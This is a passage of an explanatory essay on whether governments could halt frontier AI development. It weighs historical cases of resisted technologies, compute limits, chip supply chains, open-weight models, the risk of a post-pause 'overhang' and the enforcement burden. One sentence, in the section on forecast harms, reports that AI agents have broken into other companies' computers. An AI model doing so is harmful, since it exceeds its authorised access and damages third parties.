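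AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its researchers look for actors who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would not directly affect them. A company that stopped selling asbestos to avoid lawsuits would not qualify. The researchers find candidate cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading. They then pick a promising one and record how much value the actors gave up and why.

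AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed studies:

- Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the necessary experiments.
- Restrictions on nuclear power cost some countries $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
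- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ethics boards rarely allow them.

CFCs and genetically modified crops are on a separate list of plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators have reason to be cautious because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something good. Small groups of scientists can also be very influential while a technology is young. A near-taboo held back research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight until Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown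 more than twentyfold. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work as well for AI because so many people have already built careers in it.

### Selection, cost and poor performance

Maas and AI Impacts both looked for technologies that people gave up, so their lists cannot show how often restraint happens. Maas's 160 cases would mean that societies held back 40 percent of technologies if they came from a pool of 400 with similar incentives, but only 1 percent if the pool was 16,000, and nobody has counted it. AI Impacts asks when restraint succeeds, not how often, but to answer that it would also need to study similar cases in which restraint failed. Sandberg includes failures, which makes his conditions more useful, though he also picked his examples by hand.

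Some of the technologies may not have worked well enough or attracted enough demand. Electric cars had a large share of the American market around 1900, and Maas's essay attributes their decline partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars. But early batteries were heavy and stored little energy, which alone could explain why drivers preferred petrol. Governments banned the use of weather control as a weapon in a 1977 treaty, but their attempts at it had been unreliable, and Sandberg notes that nobody has made it useful since. He attributes the success of the bans on human cloning to very low demand.

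Korzekwa extends his doubt about nuclear power to AI Impacts' other cases, since the actors who held back might not have gained much. A faster vaccine could have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but its maker would have received only a small part of that. AI developers expect to keep much more of the value they create. In 2023, Korzekwa pointed out that the value at stake in these cases was large compared with annual AI funding, then about $100 billion. AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The two figures measure different things, but the incentive to develop AI is clearly much stronger than it was.

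The economist Robin Hanson thinks the historical record is a reason not to pause frontier AI. In *This time is always different*, he argues that regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly. He also says that nobody has ever empowered a committee to hold back a change until it judged the change good, and that authorities have typically blocked changes indefinitely, until outside forces undid the block. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 did resume once they agreed on safety rules, but they halted far less than a pause on frontier AI would.

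### What makes frontier AI harder to halt

AI is more like electricity than like CFCs in that no single product could replace it. People use the same AI model to write software, study for exams and ask about an illness. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

Governments also fear falling behind one another. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took first place on a popular ranking of AI coding ability. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States must not slow AI with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

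An early attempt to control nuclear weapons failed amid the same kind of rivalry. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux, who argues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could make that objection to a freeze on frontier AI at today's level, although the American lead is now short. The CFC treaty used money and trade restrictions to bring in reluctant countries, but China and the United States are both rich enough not to need the money.

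The harm from frontier AI is partly a forecast. AI agents have broken into other companies' computers, but the catastrophe that campaigners most fear has not happened. Countries banned gene-edited children based on a forecast, but few people wanted them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that waiting for proof may not work with AI, because nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do. He thinks governments may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it. Barnett is a researcher at MIRI, an institute that advocates a treaty against superintelligence.

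Another difficulty is algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. A legal limit on computing power therefore wears out. Suppose the limit starts out *m* times below what a dangerous model needs, and the requirement falls *r*-fold a year. The limit stops working after

t = log m / log r

years. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations today and a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴, then *m* is 100. At the slow rate the limit works for a little over four years, and at the fast rate for less than fourteen months. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses the slow rate but notes that progress is sometimes much faster. Partly for this reason, the draft would restrict research as well as training.

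Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. According to Barnett, the largest take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. By March 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*. A downloaded model needs nothing more from its maker, unlike Kodak's cameras, which became useless when the film ran out.

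Open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gaps could be longer, because developers may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models.

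Other tests give different gaps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and an average of four months across a wider set of abilities earlier in the year. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can train a model on published questions.

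If a ban applied only to the leading closed developers, open-weight developers could catch up with them within ten months and then go further. Some of them train their models on the output of closed ones, so they might take longer without a leader to imitate. A lasting ban would still have to cover them.

### What makes it easier

Only a few companies develop the most capable models. The nonprofits' suit named five, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that most frontier development takes place in the United States. A short pause could therefore start with one government. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a country that recruited many of them for a secret project might have trouble hiding it.

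Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines TSMC needs to print extremely fine circuits. Three companies make nearly all of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count new chips at a few factories, which Barnett thinks would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

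A few large companies own most of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But the amount held by everyone else is still growing, and smugglers have moved some chips without leaving records. Enough hidden chips in one place could support a large training run even if they were a tiny share of the total.

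The largest data centres are too big to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, owned by SpaceX's AI unit, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits, and shows that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

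However, seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Korzekwa notes that a building where a company is training an AI model may look much like one where it is updating a search engine. Engineers are also learning to spread one training run across several sites, which could let a company stay below a limit on the size of each site.

AI developers depend on outside capital, which makes them sensitive to even the threat of a ban. Investors are paying for data centres now because they expect better models later. If a law banned those models, much of the money would move elsewhere. But the companies and their existing investors have a strong reason to fight such a law. German utilities also had billions at stake, but they were selling a familiar product in a market that was hardly growing.

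Finally, some developers say they want rules. Amodei has asked Congress to make every frontier developer slow down, while no tobacco executive asked for similar limits on cigarettes. DuPont supported limits on CFCs only once it could expect a market for replacements. An AI company may similarly support a rule that binds its competitors but oppose one that would close its main business. Barnett expects the companies to lobby against real restraint because their leaders believe in the technology and could gain enormously from it.

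### Stopping the next model or withdrawing present ones

These conditions make it much easier to stop the next model than to withdraw existing ones. Nobody depends on a model that hasn't been trained, and training is easier to detect than a model's use. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run it.

Barnett's plan would let companies keep running today's models, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would also allow new AI systems for narrow purposes, such as research in biology and medicine.

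A government can withdraw a closed model quickly, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but it would face angry customers if the withdrawal lasted. A law could forbid companies to offer an open-weight model, which would end most commercial use but leave private copies running.

Even a closed model is hard to destroy with certainty. Developers save many copies during training and spread them over many chips. A country could delete a model and still be unable to prove it to another country, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. He therefore argues that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it.

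The distinction between the next model and present ones is also becoming less clear. If a present model could do most AI research by itself, it could keep finding cheaper training methods during a halt, so governments would have to restrict its use as well.

### Whether progress would catch up after a pause

Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because they expect an "overhang". Chips would keep improving during the pause, so when it ended, developers could suddenly use far more computing power and their models' abilities would jump. Safety researchers and the public would then have less time to adjust to each advance than if progress had been steady.

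Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued through a fourteen-month pause, the largest site would have four times the capacity by the end. If training methods also kept improving threefold a year, the first new model could have the equivalent of about fourteen times the computing power of the last one before the pause. This jump would only bring developers back to where they would have been without a pause, so dangerous models would arrive no earlier, though progress after the pause would be faster.

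In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for a case in which a war or a law stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving, and progress then quickly returned to its old trend. He found no good example in two databases, one of 135 technologies and one of 21 case studies, with several hundred graphs in all, or among the lifted bans he considered.

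The land speed record came closest. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and made no significant progress until 1963. Jet engines developed throughout that time, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite reach its earlier trend before stalling again.

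Optical cables match the predicted curve better, but no outside event caused their pause. Progress slowed because the next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, and sped up once engineers had made all three. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. Heninger also checked Prohibition, because factories improved a great deal while alcohol was illegal in the United States. He could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest a sudden, large drop in its price.

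AI Impacts offers several explanations. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with recombinant DNA. Investors and talented people leave a banned field, and the people are slow to return. A ban on AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips would improve more slowly. Heninger compares this with nuclear power. Its supporters think lighter regulation might make American plants ten times cheaper to build, but none expects plants to become a million times cheaper, as they would if costs returned to their 1960s trend.

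The search is only weak evidence, because few technologies have gone through a complete ban and then a complete repeal, so an overhang had few chances to appear. Some of Heninger's explanations also fit a short AI pause badly. Researchers would not change careers over a six-month halt, and companies would keep buying chips if they could still run existing models. Governments sometimes repeal a ban outright, as New Zealand did with its smoking law and Belgium with its nuclear phase-out. The overhang is therefore a more serious objection to a short pause with a known end date than to a long one. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit on training runs in steps.

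### Whether a lasting ban would need intrusive surveillance

Hanson objects that the powers needed to enforce a global pause "seem scary huge". Barnett describes what they might be:

- Governments would move all but small clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
- Devices on the chips would detect forbidden training.
- Officials would track every new chip from the factory.
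- Laws would restrict research that makes training cheaper or easier to spread across many sites.
- Rival countries would check one another's compliance.

Most of these measures would fall on companies that own thousands of chips, not on people with laptops. The inspections also have precedents, such as the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites although neither trusted the other. Military data centres would be harder to inspect, since a country might refuse to let a rival in even if it had nothing to hide. As a last resort, Barnett suggests, countries could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but then nobody could use the existing models either.

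The longer a ban lasts, the more intrusive its enforcement has to become. A good gaming computer can perform very roughly 10²¹ operations in a year. By the formula above, it could train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today in a year's running time after about ten years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and after just under three years if it fell sixtyfold. The computer's limited memory would make this harder in practice. But once ordinary computers could train such models, the police could not enforce a limit on training without searching people's homes. Barnett thinks that limits based on computing power would probably become infeasible.

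Governments could try to prevent this by restricting research, but that has its own drawbacks. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Many people who would accept inspections of data centres would object to inspectors questioning mathematicians about their ideas.

A ban would itself slow the research, because much of it depends on money, jobs and large experiments that a ban would remove. The history of nuclear power suggests this might happen without a police state. American utilities built few plants for decades, so engineers had fewer chances to improve them, and the rest of the economy carried on. But unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied from a portable drive, so the comparison is most reassuring while training still needs a large data centre.

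The amount of surveillance a ban needs also depends on how many violations it can survive. Korzekwa observes that the risks of most past technologies grew as people built more of them, so a rule that prevented most of the building also prevented most of the danger. The CFC treaty survived years of secret production in China because the ozone layer could still recover. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a permanent ban would have to catch every serious attempt to build such a system. A pause meant only to give safety researchers another year or two could tolerate some cheating, as long as the cheaters were well behind the frontier when the pause began.
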